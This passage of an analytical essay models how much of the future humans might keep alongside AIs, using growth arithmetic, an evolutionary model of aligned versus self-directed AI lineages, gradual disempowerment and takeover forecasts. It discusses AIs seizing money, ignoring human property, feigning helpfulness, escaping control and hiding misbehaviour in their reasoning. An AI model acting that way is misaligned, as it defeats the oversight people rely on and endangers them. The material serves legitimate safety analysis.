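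People who reject utilitarianism would still face difficult choices. If a government paid an equal basic income to everyone, including digital minds that could copy themselves in minutes, each payment would soon fall below what a human needs to live. If each mind also had a vote, humans would become a tiny minority of voters with no control over taxes or property.

In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objects that the original paper combines two different possibilities. One digital mind might benefit more from resources than one human, or a huge number of ordinary digital minds might together outweigh humanity. A policy of limiting copying would reduce claims based on the number of minds, but not claims based on how much each one benefits.

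Shulman and Bostrom think such limits are defensible. If people could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste, governments would probably restrict how many they made, or require parents to set aside money for each child. Someone who made copies of themselves might have to share one vote with the copies. Governments could apply the same rules to digital minds without treating them as inferior.

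Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of the resources and humans get 0.01%. A utilitarian would consider this 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They think most people might consider it at least 90% as good as keeping everything for humans, because digital minds would help make the total so large. By Ord's count, 0.01% would be about 1.75 million galaxies, or more than 17 million stars for each of ten billion people.

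The compromise works only if extra resources eventually stop improving human welfare, since anyone who valued every galaxy equally would see it as a loss of 99.99%. Humanity would also need a much larger share of Earth until the economy had expanded into space. Today, 0.01% of Earth's land would be about 15,000 square kilometres, roughly half the size of Belgium, and would house fewer than 20 million people at the population density of Bangladesh.

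Digital minds would soon be numerous and powerful enough to cancel the compromise. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve it and to pass that wish on to their successors. They recognise that this raises a moral problem, since many people would object to genetically engineering children to have particular loyalties. The proposal would also require humans to choose the values of new minds reliably, so it cannot replace a solution to the alignment problem.

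## Whether a human share lasts under growth and competition

Even if AIs always respect human property, humans could end up with almost none of the cosmic endowment. If AI wealth grows faster than human wealth, the human share of total wealth shrinks every year.

### How growth changes a share

As an illustration, let humans start with 99% of all wealth and AIs with 1%. Human wealth grows by 5% a year and AI wealth by 10%. After t years, human wealth divided by AI wealth is:

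99 × (1.05 / 1.10)^t

The two sides are equal after about 99 years, and after 200 years humans hold about 0.9% of the total. A larger starting share would help only a little. Starting with 99.9% would delay the point of equality by about 50 years. The gap between the growth rates matters far more. The table varies that gap while keeping the same starting shares and 5% human growth.

| Yearly growth of AI wealth (assumed) | Years until the two are equal | Human share after 200 years |
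|---|---|---|
| 6% | 485 | 94% |
| 7% | 244 | 69% |
| 10% | 99 | 0.9% |
| 20% | 34 | 0.000000025% |

Even at the same 10% annual return, AI wealth would grow faster than human wealth if AIs reinvested everything and humans spent half their income. Humans could prevent most of the resulting decline in their share by keeping their spending at its first-year level instead of raising it as they grew richer. Their share would then never fall below 98%. A lasting difference in returns is harder to deal with. If AI managers kept one percentage point of a 10% return as their fee, human wealth would halve relative to AI wealth every 76 years even if humans spent nothing.

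Neither side can grow like this forever, because the endowment is finite. Once every reachable galaxy has an owner and holdings are secure, shares change only through sales and gifts. Differences in growth therefore matter most early on, while there is still a lot to claim. If energy use in the first example grows in step with wealth, starting from today's level of about 20 trillion watts, the two economies would together use all of the Sun's output after about 370 years. Humans would by then have less than four millionths of that output, which would still be about 7,500 times the sunlight that falls on Earth.

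Beyond the Solar System, the speed of spacecraft limits growth, and unclaimed stars go to whoever arrives first. If human craft travelled at half the speed of light and left a century before AI craft travelling at 80%, the AI craft would overtake them 133 light-years from Earth and reach everything beyond that point first. A head start would therefore help humans little unless their craft were as fast as the AIs' or the two groups divided the galaxies before anyone left.

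### Capital that AIs own

Growiec and colleagues left AI-owned capital out of their comparison of taxes, but they do describe where it might lead. In one version of their model, output (Y) depends on machines (K) and instructions (S), and the instructions come from human thinking (H) and AI (A):

Y = [αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ]^(1/θ)

S = [βH^ω + (1 − β)A^ω]^(1/ω)

The weights α and β show how much each input contributes. θ is negative, so extra machines are of little use without extra instructions. If ω is also negative, AI is only a tool for human thinkers. If ω is above zero and no more than one, AI alone can supply the instructions.

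For example, let α be one half and θ be −1, and start with one unit each of machines and instructions, which produce one unit of output. If the economy relies on human thinking, and humans build 100 times as many machines but have no more instructions to give, output rises only to 1.98 and can never reach 2, however many machines they add. If AIs have 100 times as many machines and instructions, their output is 100.

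AIs could get their first capital in several ways. A company might let an AI decide how to spend its profits because this helped it compete, or the AI might take control of the money. The law might recognise the AI as a person, or the AI might act through people who signed documents on its behalf. If AIs then respected human property, human and AI economies would exist side by side. Growiec and colleagues expect that the AI-owned share of all machines would then approach 100%, while the human economy would stay fairly stagnant.

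They expect this but do not derive it from a model of how much each side saves. It also doesn't follow from the production function alone. As AI supplies more of the instructions, wages shrink as a share of income, but humans still own as many machines as before. They could hire AIs to run those machines and earn the same return as AI owners. Hiring them should be cheap, since AI software's share of income falls towards zero in this model. The human fraction would disappear only if AIs saved more than humans or kept their best services for themselves.

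Growiec and colleagues also warn that two economies on one planet might clash over energy, land and minerals, and that capable AIs might then ignore human property rights.

### Alignment as insurance

Growth can change how AIs behave as well as how much they own. If some AIs help humans and others spend everything on copying themselves, the second kind might replace the first by multiplying faster. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a theoretical model of population growth, taken from evolutionary theory, to work out when helpful AIs would survive this competition. The model counts people and copies of AIs, not wealth or galaxies.

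A lineage in the model is a group of AI copies that share the same trained system and infrastructure. In each cycle of training and deployment, which might last three months to a year, a copy can put all its resources into producing more copies or give up a fraction c of those resources to provide a service for humans. Lo and Zhao call the helpful copies aligned, whatever their goals, and the others self-directed. Each cycle also has a probability p of a failure that hits the whole lineage at once, such as a fault in its shared software or the loss of its power supply. Copies then survive only if someone restores them.

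Humans restore an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they direct their help. Let h_H be the humans' capacity to restore copies, h_A the lineage's own capacity, and m the number of new copies that a self-directed copy produces in a normal cycle. If a fraction f of the lineage is aligned, its average growth rate is:

p·log[(1 − s)h_H + h_A + f(2s − 1)h_H] + (1 − p)·log[m(1 − fc)]

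The first part is growth after a failure, which rises with f as long as humans favour aligned copies. The second is growth in a normal cycle, which falls with f. The formula uses logarithms because growth compounds, so a lineage that loses everything once has nothing left to multiply. Lineages with the highest growth rate eventually outnumber the rest, and the value of f that gives the highest rate is:

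f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

If the formula gives a number below zero or above one, f* is zero or one.

An aligned lineage gives up c in normal times and gets human help after a disaster. The first term shows that alignment is worth more to the lineage when disasters are frequent and c is low. The second term subtracts the help that self-directed copies get by mistake, and the third subtracts the lineage's ability to repair itself. The table applies the formula with failures in 5% of cycles and c at 10%.

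| Accuracy of human help (s) | Self-repair as a fraction of human repair | Aligned fraction (f*) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 95% | 0 | 45% |
| 95% | 20% | 24% |
| 95% | 45% | 0 |
| 75% | 0 | 2.5% |
| 70% | 0 | 0 |

An AI's dependence on humans is not enough to make it helpful. If humans restored every copy equally, unhelpful lineages would get the same protection as their helpful rivals without the burden of helping.

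Giving aligned copies extra resources in normal times can achieve more than rescue after disasters. If humans judge alignment perfectly and the extra resources for each aligned copy are worth at least the premium, the lineage loses nothing by being aligned, and every copy becomes aligned.

The insurance argument also depends on copies acting independently, so that some can be aligned while others are not. But copies of one system may well all behave alike. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao find that a lineage whose copies all behave alike is either fully aligned or not aligned at all. With the table's failure rate and premium, and perfect human judgement, it is fully aligned only while its capacity for self-repair is below about 16% of the human capacity. A mixed lineage would keep some alignment until that figure reached about 53%.

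### The two thresholds

Alignment disappears if humans direct their help too inaccurately or if AIs can repair themselves too well. If failures occur in 2% of cycles and the premium is 10%, humans must judge correctly more than about 86% of the time for alignment to last, even if AIs cannot repair themselves at all. Even if humans always judge correctly, alignment disappears once a lineage can restore about a fifth as much as humans can.

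A lineage could cross the second threshold by putting resources into its own repair systems. As long as helping humans gives more protection for the same resources, the lineage devotes nothing to self-repair. Once self-repair gives more protection, the lineage switches to it completely, and alignment drops abruptly to zero. Growth can have a similar effect without any new technology. If humans have a fixed capacity for repair, each copy can expect less help as the AI population grows, so helping humans becomes less worthwhile.

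People could also stop choosing carefully which AIs they help. Checking how AIs behave takes effort, but aligned AIs also benefit people who don't check. In Lo and Zhao's model, if everyone benefits equally, people who check are at a disadvantage and eventually die out. If checkers get enough extra benefit, checking can spread, but only once enough people already do it. The model treats checking as an inherited trait, which is unrealistic because governments could pay inspectors. The problem is still real, though, because each country might prefer to leave the expense to others.

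Even if AIs remain partly aligned, they may not be aligned enough for humans to survive. The growth rate of the human population in the model is:

γ + Λ·[f·β₊ − (1 − f)·β₋]

Here γ is human growth without AI, β₊ is the benefit from aligned copies, and β₋ is the harm from self-directed ones. Λ is the influence of AIs, which rises with their number relative to people. If Λ can rise without limit, f, the fraction of copies that are aligned, must be above β₋/(β₊ + β₋). For example, if a self-directed copy does half as much harm as an aligned copy does good, more than a third of copies must be aligned.

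If f is too low and AIs can outgrow humans without their help, the human population falls towards zero. If f is high enough, both populations grow without limit. AIs may still grow faster, so the human share can go to zero even in what Lo and Zhao call coexistence.

A test of the survival condition used 400,000 random combinations of inputs drawn from illustrative ranges. With no self-repair and no payment in normal times, alignment was high enough to meet the condition in 2.4% of the combinations. A payment worth 20% of a copy's normal output raised this to 36%. These percentages are not probabilities of survival, because nobody knows the real values of the inputs and there is no record of failures like those in the model. But the comparison suggests that regular payment for good behaviour would protect humans better than rescue alone.

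Humans are safest if AIs cannot repair themselves. A shrinking human population can then restore fewer AI copies, so the AI population collapses before it can eliminate humanity. When AIs can repair themselves, the result may depend on luck. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, and in 52% of them alignment rose high enough within ten human generations to secure human growth. In one successful run, the AIs had five failures in the first human generation, which held them back while the human population grew. In one unsuccessful run, they had only one failure in that time and grew too quickly.

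### What happens when control ends

Humans can also restrict AIs directly, for example by refusing to deploy those that behave badly. In the model, this penalty removes a fraction of the new copies an AI would otherwise make. It must outweigh what an AI loses by helping humans. But evaluators make mistakes, so a very heavy penalty also hurts many helpful AIs. It then favours AIs that only appear helpful, or that copy themselves where humans have no control.

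In one example, an AI uses 10% of its resources to help, 15% to appear helpful and 20% to escape, and evaluators are wrong 10% of the time. Penalties between about 12% and 56% favour genuine help, while heavier ones favour pretence. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues as a real case of the same problem. When training penalised AI systems for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, strong pressure led them to hide it instead of stopping.

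The alignment that control produces can fade once control ends. Suppose helping costs 5%, humans now help all AIs equally, and each human generation contains 50 AI cycles. In a single human generation, the number of fully aligned copies relative to self-directed ones falls to about 8% of what it was:

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077

The decline can be much slower if humans still favour helpful AIs, but too weakly to prevent it. In three such cases simulated by Lo and Zhao, the aligned fraction averaged at least 87% over the first human generation after control ended. It eventually fell to 48%, 38% and 20%, typically taking 12 to 45 human generations to get close to those levels. People could therefore live among well-behaved AIs for centuries and wrongly conclude that the arrangement was stable.

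The human half of the model is its weakest part. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AIs make the human population grow, but birth rates have usually fallen as people have become richer. They describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. The warning about AIs needs fewer assumptions, only that AIs differ in how they treat humans, pass these differences on, and multiply at different rates.

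### Gradual disempowerment

Humans might also lose control without anyone deciding to give it up. In another appendix, Lo and Zhao suppose that people can either keep up skills that don't depend on AI, which takes effort, or rely on AI completely. As AI breakdowns become rarer, fewer people keep their independent skills, and humans lose the ability to restrict AIs.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the same thing could happen throughout society. In their view, economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well because they depend on people. People influence them directly as voters and customers, and also indirectly, because nothing works without human labour and thought. If AIs do the work better, the indirect influence disappears and the direct influence weakens.

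Competition would drive the change. A company that kept human managers would lose business to one that didn't. A government that raised its revenue from AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. Companies that profited from replacing people could spend some of those profits on influencing laws and public opinion, which would make it easier to replace more people. This could happen even if every AI obeyed its owner and none conspired with other AIs.

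The human share depends on the rules of ownership, which could change. The growth example assumed that humans keep what they own and that their wealth grows by 5% a year. A government that depended on AI companies might let AIs own more property, or tax human owners to pay for AI projects. Human wealth could then grow more slowly or shrink.

Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in extinction, because people need substantial resources by global standards to live well. This is a serious danger while the AI economy is confined to Earth and competes with people for land and energy. It would be less serious once AIs had spread into space, where a tiny fraction of their resources could support everyone. Humans would have to keep enough of Earth to survive until then.

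Even if people can tell the AIs they own what to do, an owner who lets an AI act alone will often do better than one who checks every decision. Owners could therefore keep legal title to their companies while AIs made all the choices. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue, limiting AI ownership of property, and giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping this loss of human control.

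*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted AI progress. People might keep much of their influence if they recognised the trend early and could agree to halt it. But any company or country that held back alone would lose ground to the others.

### Whether AIs could keep a commitment

AIs could resist evolutionary pressure far better than animals can, because natural selection needs variation, and a program can copy itself exactly and check the copy for errors. If early AIs committed themselves to leaving humans a certain share, and knew how to align their successors, the commitment could last indefinitely. Lo and Zhao's results allow for this. In their model, selection can spread a less aligned lineage only if one already exists, so competition would not erode a commitment that every AI held equally.

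But the commitment would have to cover every AI. Suppose again that helping humans leaves a lineage with 5% fewer copies each cycle, and that humans don't favour helpful AIs. If one copy in a million belongs to a lineage that gives humans nothing, that lineage will outnumber the rest after about 270 cycles, or between five and six human generations. The other AIs would have to find it and stop it early. They would have their own reasons to, because unlimited competition would force them to give up everything they value except growth.

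Distance would make competition weaker in some places and stronger in others. Signals take years to travel between neighbouring stars, so a single AI might control everything around its own star and face little threat from distant rivals. It could then spare resources for humans. At the edge of settled space, however, the fastest craft reach unclaimed stars first, and other AIs would struggle to monitor those craft. An AI that slowed down to set aside galaxies for humans would claim less territory than the other expanding AIs unless they did the same.

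A promise never to take human property would not stop the human share from becoming tiny as the economy grows. To protect the share itself, AIs would have to promise humans part of all new wealth. In the example where human wealth grows by 5% a year and AI wealth by 10%, suppose AIs give humans 10% of their income every year. AI wealth then grows by 9% a year, and the human share settles at 20% instead of falling towards zero. If AIs give only 1%, it settles at about 2%.

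### A smaller share of a larger total

People can become much richer while their share falls. In the same example without transfers, humans hold less than 1% of all wealth after 200 years, but they have about 17,000 times as much as they started with.

Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, gives a simple condition for when growth makes up for a smaller share. If a household's share of all consumption is multiplied by φ, and total consumption rises by a fraction η, the household can consume more only if:

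φ × (1 + η) > 1

In Chen's example, the household's share of total consumption halves while the total rises by 50%, so the household consumes 25% less. With half its former share, it would be better off only if the total more than doubled. The winners in this model are human owners of AI companies, and AI agents wrote all of the paper except its preface. But the doubling condition is arithmetic and would be the same if the gains went to AIs.

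The European aristocracy is an encouraging example. Aristocrats lost most of their power as their countries industrialised, but their descendants still tend to be richer than average, and they have vaccines, electricity and air travel. Most other people have never had much power, since one vote hardly ever decides an election and one customer has almost no effect on prices. Many people might not mind if AIs replaced the distant officials and bankers who already make most of the important decisions, as long as life kept improving. A very small human share might even be safer than a large one, because AIs would gain less by taking it.

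But aristocrats lost power to other humans, who wanted property rights for themselves and lived in much the same way. Ordinary people also became better off during those centuries, largely because employers needed their work and governments needed their support. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove both of these sources of influence.

Shares also matter more for things nobody can produce, such as land. If humans and AIs spent the same fraction of their wealth on land, humans would own land in proportion to their share of wealth. With 0.9% of Earth's land, they would have about 1.3 million square kilometres, roughly the area of Peru. Ten billion people would live there at almost the density of Singapore, even if they had 17,000 times as many manufactured goods. They could avoid this by refusing to sell their land, and AIs might prefer to build in space anyway.

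Galaxies are like land in this respect, since economic growth can't increase the number within reach.

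## Expected shares under each outcome, and what they are worth

Nesov and Greenblatt have each estimated how likely AIs are to push humanity aside. Combining their probabilities with assumed shares gives a rough estimate of how much of the cosmic endowment humans should expect to keep. Neither has published such a figure, so the result is an illustration that uses assumptions wherever they gave no number.

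### Combining the forecasts

The formula for the expected share uses a human share for each outcome. Suppose humans get nothing if they die out, a billionth of the endowment (about one galaxy like the Milky Way) if they survive but are disempowered, and nearly all of it otherwise.

Nesov's 2026 probabilities fit these outcomes directly, but Greenblatt's have to be converted. He puts the chance of a misaligned takeover at about 40% and, in his notes for Redwood Research, the chance that a takeover causes extinction at about 25%. Multiplying the two gives a 10% chance of extinction, which leaves 30% for takeovers that people survive. The table also rests on three assumptions: those survivors keep very little, only a takeover causes extinction, and humans keep nearly everything if there is no takeover.

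| Outcome | Assumed human share | Nesov | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 15–30% | 10% |
| Survival with a very small share | 10⁻⁹ | 63–77% | 30% |
| Large share | 1 | 7–8.5% | 60% |
| **Expected human share** | | **7–8.5%** | **60%** |

An outcome in which humans survive but keep only a billionth of everything adds less than a billionth to either total. In Nesov's forecast, disempowered humans would have to keep about 11% of everything for disempowerment to contribute as much as the best outcome.

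On Nesov's figures, humans have an expected share of 8% but a more than 90% chance of getting a billionth or less. His median outcome is that humans get a billionth, while Greenblatt's is that they keep nearly everything.

Greenblatt's 60% depends more on the added assumptions. He leaves open how often people would deliberately appoint AIs as their successors. If they did so in a quarter of the futures without a takeover, and the successors kept everything, the expected human share would fall to 45%. His two probabilities also come from different discussions. The 25% applies to takeovers in which AIs seize effectively all power, and it leaves out futures in which digital descendants of humans hold an appreciable part of that power. The 40% uses his broader definition.

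### What a very small share is worth

If value saturates early, a good life for everyone in one galaxy is worth almost as much as a good life for everyone across all of them. The expected value of the future is then close to the chance that humans survive, which is 70–85% on Nesov's figures and 90% on Greenblatt's. If value is linear in resources, a billionth of them is worth a billionth as much, so the expected value equals the expected share. The two forecasts are fairly close on the saturating view but differ at least sevenfold on the linear one.

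"Saturating" can also mean different things. The table shows human welfare under the allocation model's curve, 1 − exp(−s/k), for two shares that AIs might leave humans.

| Resources that set the scale (k) | Value if humans keep the sunlight that falls on Earth | Value if humans keep one galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's present energy use, 3 × 10⁻³⁴ | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| One star for each of ten billion people, 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 99.995% |
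| One percent of the endowment, 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻²⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |

Someone who agrees with Nesov that people need at least a star each could therefore hold a saturating view and still count survival on Earth's sunlight as an almost total loss. On that view, his forecast would have an expected value of 70–85% if AIs left humanity a galaxy, and 7–8.5% if they left it only one planet's sunlight.

### Which risk looks largest

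The choice between the two valuations can reverse the order of priorities. Suppose one project would make AIs spare everyone after a takeover without giving them any more resources, and another would halve the chance of a takeover. Using Greenblatt's figures:

| Change (assumed) | Expected value if value saturates | Expected value if value is linear |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% |
| AIs spare everyone after a takeover | 100% | 60% |
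| Chance of takeover falls from 40% to 20% | 95% | 80% |

Sparing everyone does twice as much good as halving the chance of takeover if value saturates, but no good if value is linear in the share humans keep. The contrast is even greater with Nesov's figures. Extinction loses 15–30 percentage points in both cases, while disempowerment loses nothing if value saturates and 63–77 points if it is linear.

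Greenblatt wrote that, on typical worldviews, whether the chance of extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90% probably shouldn't change people's actions much. That is right if people care mainly about the endowment, because the expected linear value is 60% in both cases. On the saturating view, the expected value would fall from 96% to 64% as the chance of extinction rose from 10% to 90%.

### Why a small share might be enough

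The participant in the 2026 exchange who was content with a tenth of the galaxy for humans would accept that division even if ten times as many happy people could otherwise have existed, because the participant cared more about guarantees for existing people.

Ordinary self-interest mostly supports the same conclusion, since personal comfort takes so few resources. But *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that selfish wishes can be linear too. Someone would never have enough if they thought 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, collected galaxies for their own sake, or wanted a larger work of art than a rival's.

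A linear view also justifies a gamble that many people find unacceptable. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy and free lives, wars have ended, and animals hardly suffer. If this utopia stayed within the solar system, then on a linear view a guarantee of it would be worse than a 0.001% chance of a near-best future with extinction otherwise.

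### Why a pleasant future might still be a catastrophe

People on the other side accept that the small future would be wonderful but object to what it leaves unused. *The Governance Problem and the "Pretty Good" X-Risk* (Stein-Perlman, 2021) considers a bargain in which people live superbly but never use anything beyond the solar system. If an astronomical number of wonderful planets is astronomically better than one, accepting this bargain would be an existential catastrophe, even though nobody alive would suffer from it. A reader doubted that this outcome was likely or stable, because most visions of humanity's future include expansion into space. Stein-Perlman no longer endorses the essay.

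Moorhouse and MacAskill make the case more systematically. They count one future as more than twice as good as another if a 50-50 gamble between the better future and extinction is preferable to a guarantee of the worse one. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve. If value is linear in resources, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the value of that best future, provided that nobody used the other galaxies for extremely good ends.

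Whether an upper limit on value would make a small future good enough depends largely on what the limit applies to. If it applies to the whole universe, humanity can change the total by only a tiny amount, because the universe is far larger than the part we can reach and probably contains many other civilisations. Any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, so value is linear in practice on this view.

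A view could instead limit the value of the difference that humanity makes. The result then depends on how the view combines good and bad things. Suppose it scores them separately, with the same limit on each, and one solar system's worth of happiness reaches more than half the limit on good things. One solar system's worth of misery must then reach more than half the limit on bad things. A civilisation that filled every galaxy with happy lives but allowed that much misery somewhere would therefore miss out on more than half the possible value.

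This matters for the 70–85% estimate, which ignores what AIs do with their galaxies. If AIs caused suffering around just one of their stars, and this view counted it, the value of a comfortable human future could fall by more than half.

The remaining option is to subtract bad things from good ones before applying the limit. A small pleasant future can then be nearly as good as possible, but so can one that contains vast misery. If a million galaxies of happiness exactly cancelled a million galaxies of misery, adding a single common-sense utopia would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that few plausible views make a great future easy to achieve.

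Their argument weakens the saturating view as a theory of what makes the whole future good. It is less effective against someone who cares only about particular people, such as those alive today, and doesn't want to rank possible universes. That person can reasonably be satisfied if those people have long, good lives.

### Dividing belief between the two views

Someone unsure whether value saturates or is linear could give each view half the weight. If we assume a 20% chance of extinction, which is within Nesov's range, his forecast is worth 80% if value saturates and 8% if it is linear, for an average of 44%. The average for Greenblatt's forecast is 75%.

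These averages assume that the distance from extinction to the best possible future is equally large on both views. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject that assumption because of what it would have implied in the 1920s, when astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. Anyone using this method would have had to give the linear view less than a billionth of its earlier weight in decisions about things of a known size, simply because the universe had more galaxies than expected.

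The methods they find more plausible give the linear view more influence than a simple average does, at least when every option is better than extinction. How much more depends on the method. In one example, the choice is between a cautious plan that almost guarantees a common-sense utopia and a bold plan with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 10% chance of a dystopia. One method slightly favours the cautious plan, while another strongly favours the bold one.

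Expressing value as a fraction of the best possible future can also mislead. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns that a tiny fraction sounds barren or hollow, even though the future it describes could be far better than the world today.

### How well humans would use a large share

Calling the best outcome 100% assumes that humans would use the galaxies as well as possible. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, separates the chance of avoiding a near-worthless future, S, from the value of the future if we do avoid one, F. The expected value is roughly S × F. Removing all the risk of a near-worthless future would add (1 − S)F, and making every surviving future as good as possible would add S(1 − F). The second gain divided by the first is:

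S(1 − F) / [(1 − S)F]

MacAskill's main example uses 80% for S and 10% for F, which makes the second gain 36 times as large as the first. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, he counts disempowerment by a valueless superintelligence as a near-worthless future even if people survive. On a linear view, S is therefore close to the chance that humans keep a large share, and the same formula applies to the other two forecasts. The last two rows assume his 10% for F.

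| Source of S | S | F | Gain from better use ÷ gain from avoiding near-worthless futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's main example | 80% | 10% | 36 |
| MacAskill's most extreme example | 99% | 1% | 9,801 |
| Greenblatt | 60% | 10% | 13.5 |
| Nesov, with 20% extinction | 8% | 10% | 0.8 |

The two gains are equal when S equals F; otherwise, raising the lower one gains more. MacAskill's case for concentrating on better use is strong if humans will probably keep control, but not if Nesov is right. MacAskill says only that the two kinds of work are in the same range of priority. He thinks the strongest objection is that improving the distant future at all is difficult.

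His 10% is a judgement. According to Forethought, he used to expect less than 1% of the achievable value if humanity survived, then nearly 10%, and finally 5–10%. Multiplying the expected shares above by 5–10% would give about 3–6% of the best feasible value for Greenblatt and 0.4–0.8% for Nesov.

One reason for such low figures is that a future may need to go well in several ways at once, such as how it treats digital minds, how much freedom people have and how many people exist. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this by multiplying several independent scores, each equally likely to be anywhere between zero and one. Their results match a calculation with five scores, where each score averages one half but the product averages only 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others scores 0.034. The real factors may not be independent, and a wise society might improve all of them together.

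Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn them $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Forethought takes this as weak evidence that people wouldn't spend most of a vast fortune on others, though today's billionaires could still find many more things to buy.

### Compromise between people who value different things

If some people need little and others value every galaxy, both can get nearly everything they want. Forethought gives the example of a majority that wants a common-sense utopia and a minority that wants the greatest total well-being. If the majority took the Milky Way and left all the other galaxies to the minority, the minority would give up only one galaxy in 20 billion.

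Nesov's most likely outcome resembles this bargain, except that AIs hold the other galaxies. The difference may hardly matter to humans whose wishes can be satisfied with limited resources, but those who want the whole universe used well would lose almost everything. They would have had to make their agreement before AIs gained control.

*Stratified Utopia* describes a similar division, in which ordinary human values shape nearby resources and more exotic values shape distant ones, and gives something like this a probability of about 5%. For it to happen, resources would have to go to whoever valued them most, both kinds of values would need comparable influence, their holders would have to want different places, and the division would have to last. The 5% is a judgement about how people will divide the universe, so we can't use it to estimate how much AIs would take.

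Trade helps much less when everyone's values are linear, because each group wants every galaxy for its own purpose. Two groups might still find a use that satisfies both. For example, people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom could create minds that are both blissful and wise. But if each group's ideal use is very specific, a combined use may be hardly better than dividing the galaxies.

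They could also pool their resources for something they all value, as Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* proposes. Suppose 100 owners have one galaxy each. Every owner values a galaxy spent on their own project at 1 and a galaxy spent on a shared project at 0.1, no matter whose galaxy it is. Acting alone, each would choose their own project and get 1. If all 100 agreed to spend their galaxies on the shared project, each would get 10. These numbers are assumed, but they show how an enforceable agreement could make the human share more valuable without making it larger.

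Bargaining also creates an opening for threats: someone who didn't mind suffering could threaten to cause a great deal of it unless others handed over resources. Forethought concludes that, on many moral views, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value. Concentrated power is also a problem, because a good compromise requires people with good values to have something to bargain with.

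### What AIs' galaxies might be worth

The calculations so far assign no value to what AIs do with their share. This assumption is reasonable if the question is how well humans do, but it needs an argument from an impartial point of view, because AIs might have lives worth living or create other beings that do.

Supporters of delay often compare AI takeover to an asteroid that wipes out humanity. One critic points out that an asteroid could end civilisation, whereas AIs that replaced humans could build one across many galaxies. The critic thinks that treating the two losses as equal usually reflects a preference for the human species, unless someone can show that AIs would have less valuable lives or worse aims. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* similarly concludes that, for someone who wants the greatest total well-being, alignment research may be neutral unless it makes future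 minds more likely to be conscious or their lives more valuable.

Critics reply that people have no guide to what is valuable except human values, which AIs may not share. Uncertainty about AIs is also no reason to assume that their civilisation would be as good as ours. Another reply, in the discussion of the same post, is that nearly all the value in the distant future would come from deliberate attempts to create it, rather than as a by-product of economic activity. If so, even conscious, economically active AIs would create little of that value unless some of them wanted to make the universe better and were right about how to do it.

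This second reply seems stronger, but it applies to humans too. MacAskill estimates that humans would achieve only 5–10% of what is possible. If so, a takeover by AIs that achieved the same share would lose nothing by this impartial measure. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to achieve far less, because they doubt that a superintelligence would preserve consciousness at all.

To include AIs' galaxies in the calculation, let v be the value of a galaxy that AIs use, relative to one that humans use. If AIs get everything that humans don't, including after human extinction, then:

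expected value = human share + (1 − human share) × v

| Value of AI use relative to human use (v, assumed) | Nesov | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 80% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

If AIs filled their galaxies with suffering, v would be negative. On Nesov's figures, a v of about −0.09 would cancel out the value of the futures in which humans keep a large share.

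### Which input matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The baseline assumes linear value, no value in AIs' galaxies, and Nesov's forecast with a 20% chance of extinction.

| Change | Nesov | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 60% |
| Nobody dies out, but the extra survivors keep only a billionth | 8% | 60% |
| Disempowered humans keep 10% of everything | 15% | 63% |
| AIs own half of everything even in the best outcome | 4% | 30% |
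| AIs use their galaxies half as well as humans would | 54% | 80% |
| Each forecast takes the other's chance of a large share | 60% | 8% |
| Value saturates well below one galaxy | 80% | 90% |

Nesov's forecast changes the most, rising by 72 percentage points if value saturates. The largest change in Greenblatt's forecast is 52 points, which occurs if humans have only Nesov's chance of a large share. These rankings depend on the ranges tested. If AIs' galaxies could be worth anywhere from nothing to as much as humans' galaxies, their value would matter more than the shape of human value.

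The assumption that humans keep everything in the best outcome may also be wrong. Suppose they accepted Shulman and Bostrom's proposed division, with 0.01% for humans and the rest for digital minds. If only the human part counted and value were proportional to resources, Greenblatt's 60% would fall to about 0.006%. If value stopped increasing below one galaxy, the corresponding figure would stay at 90%, because 0.01% of the endowment is still more than a million galaxies.
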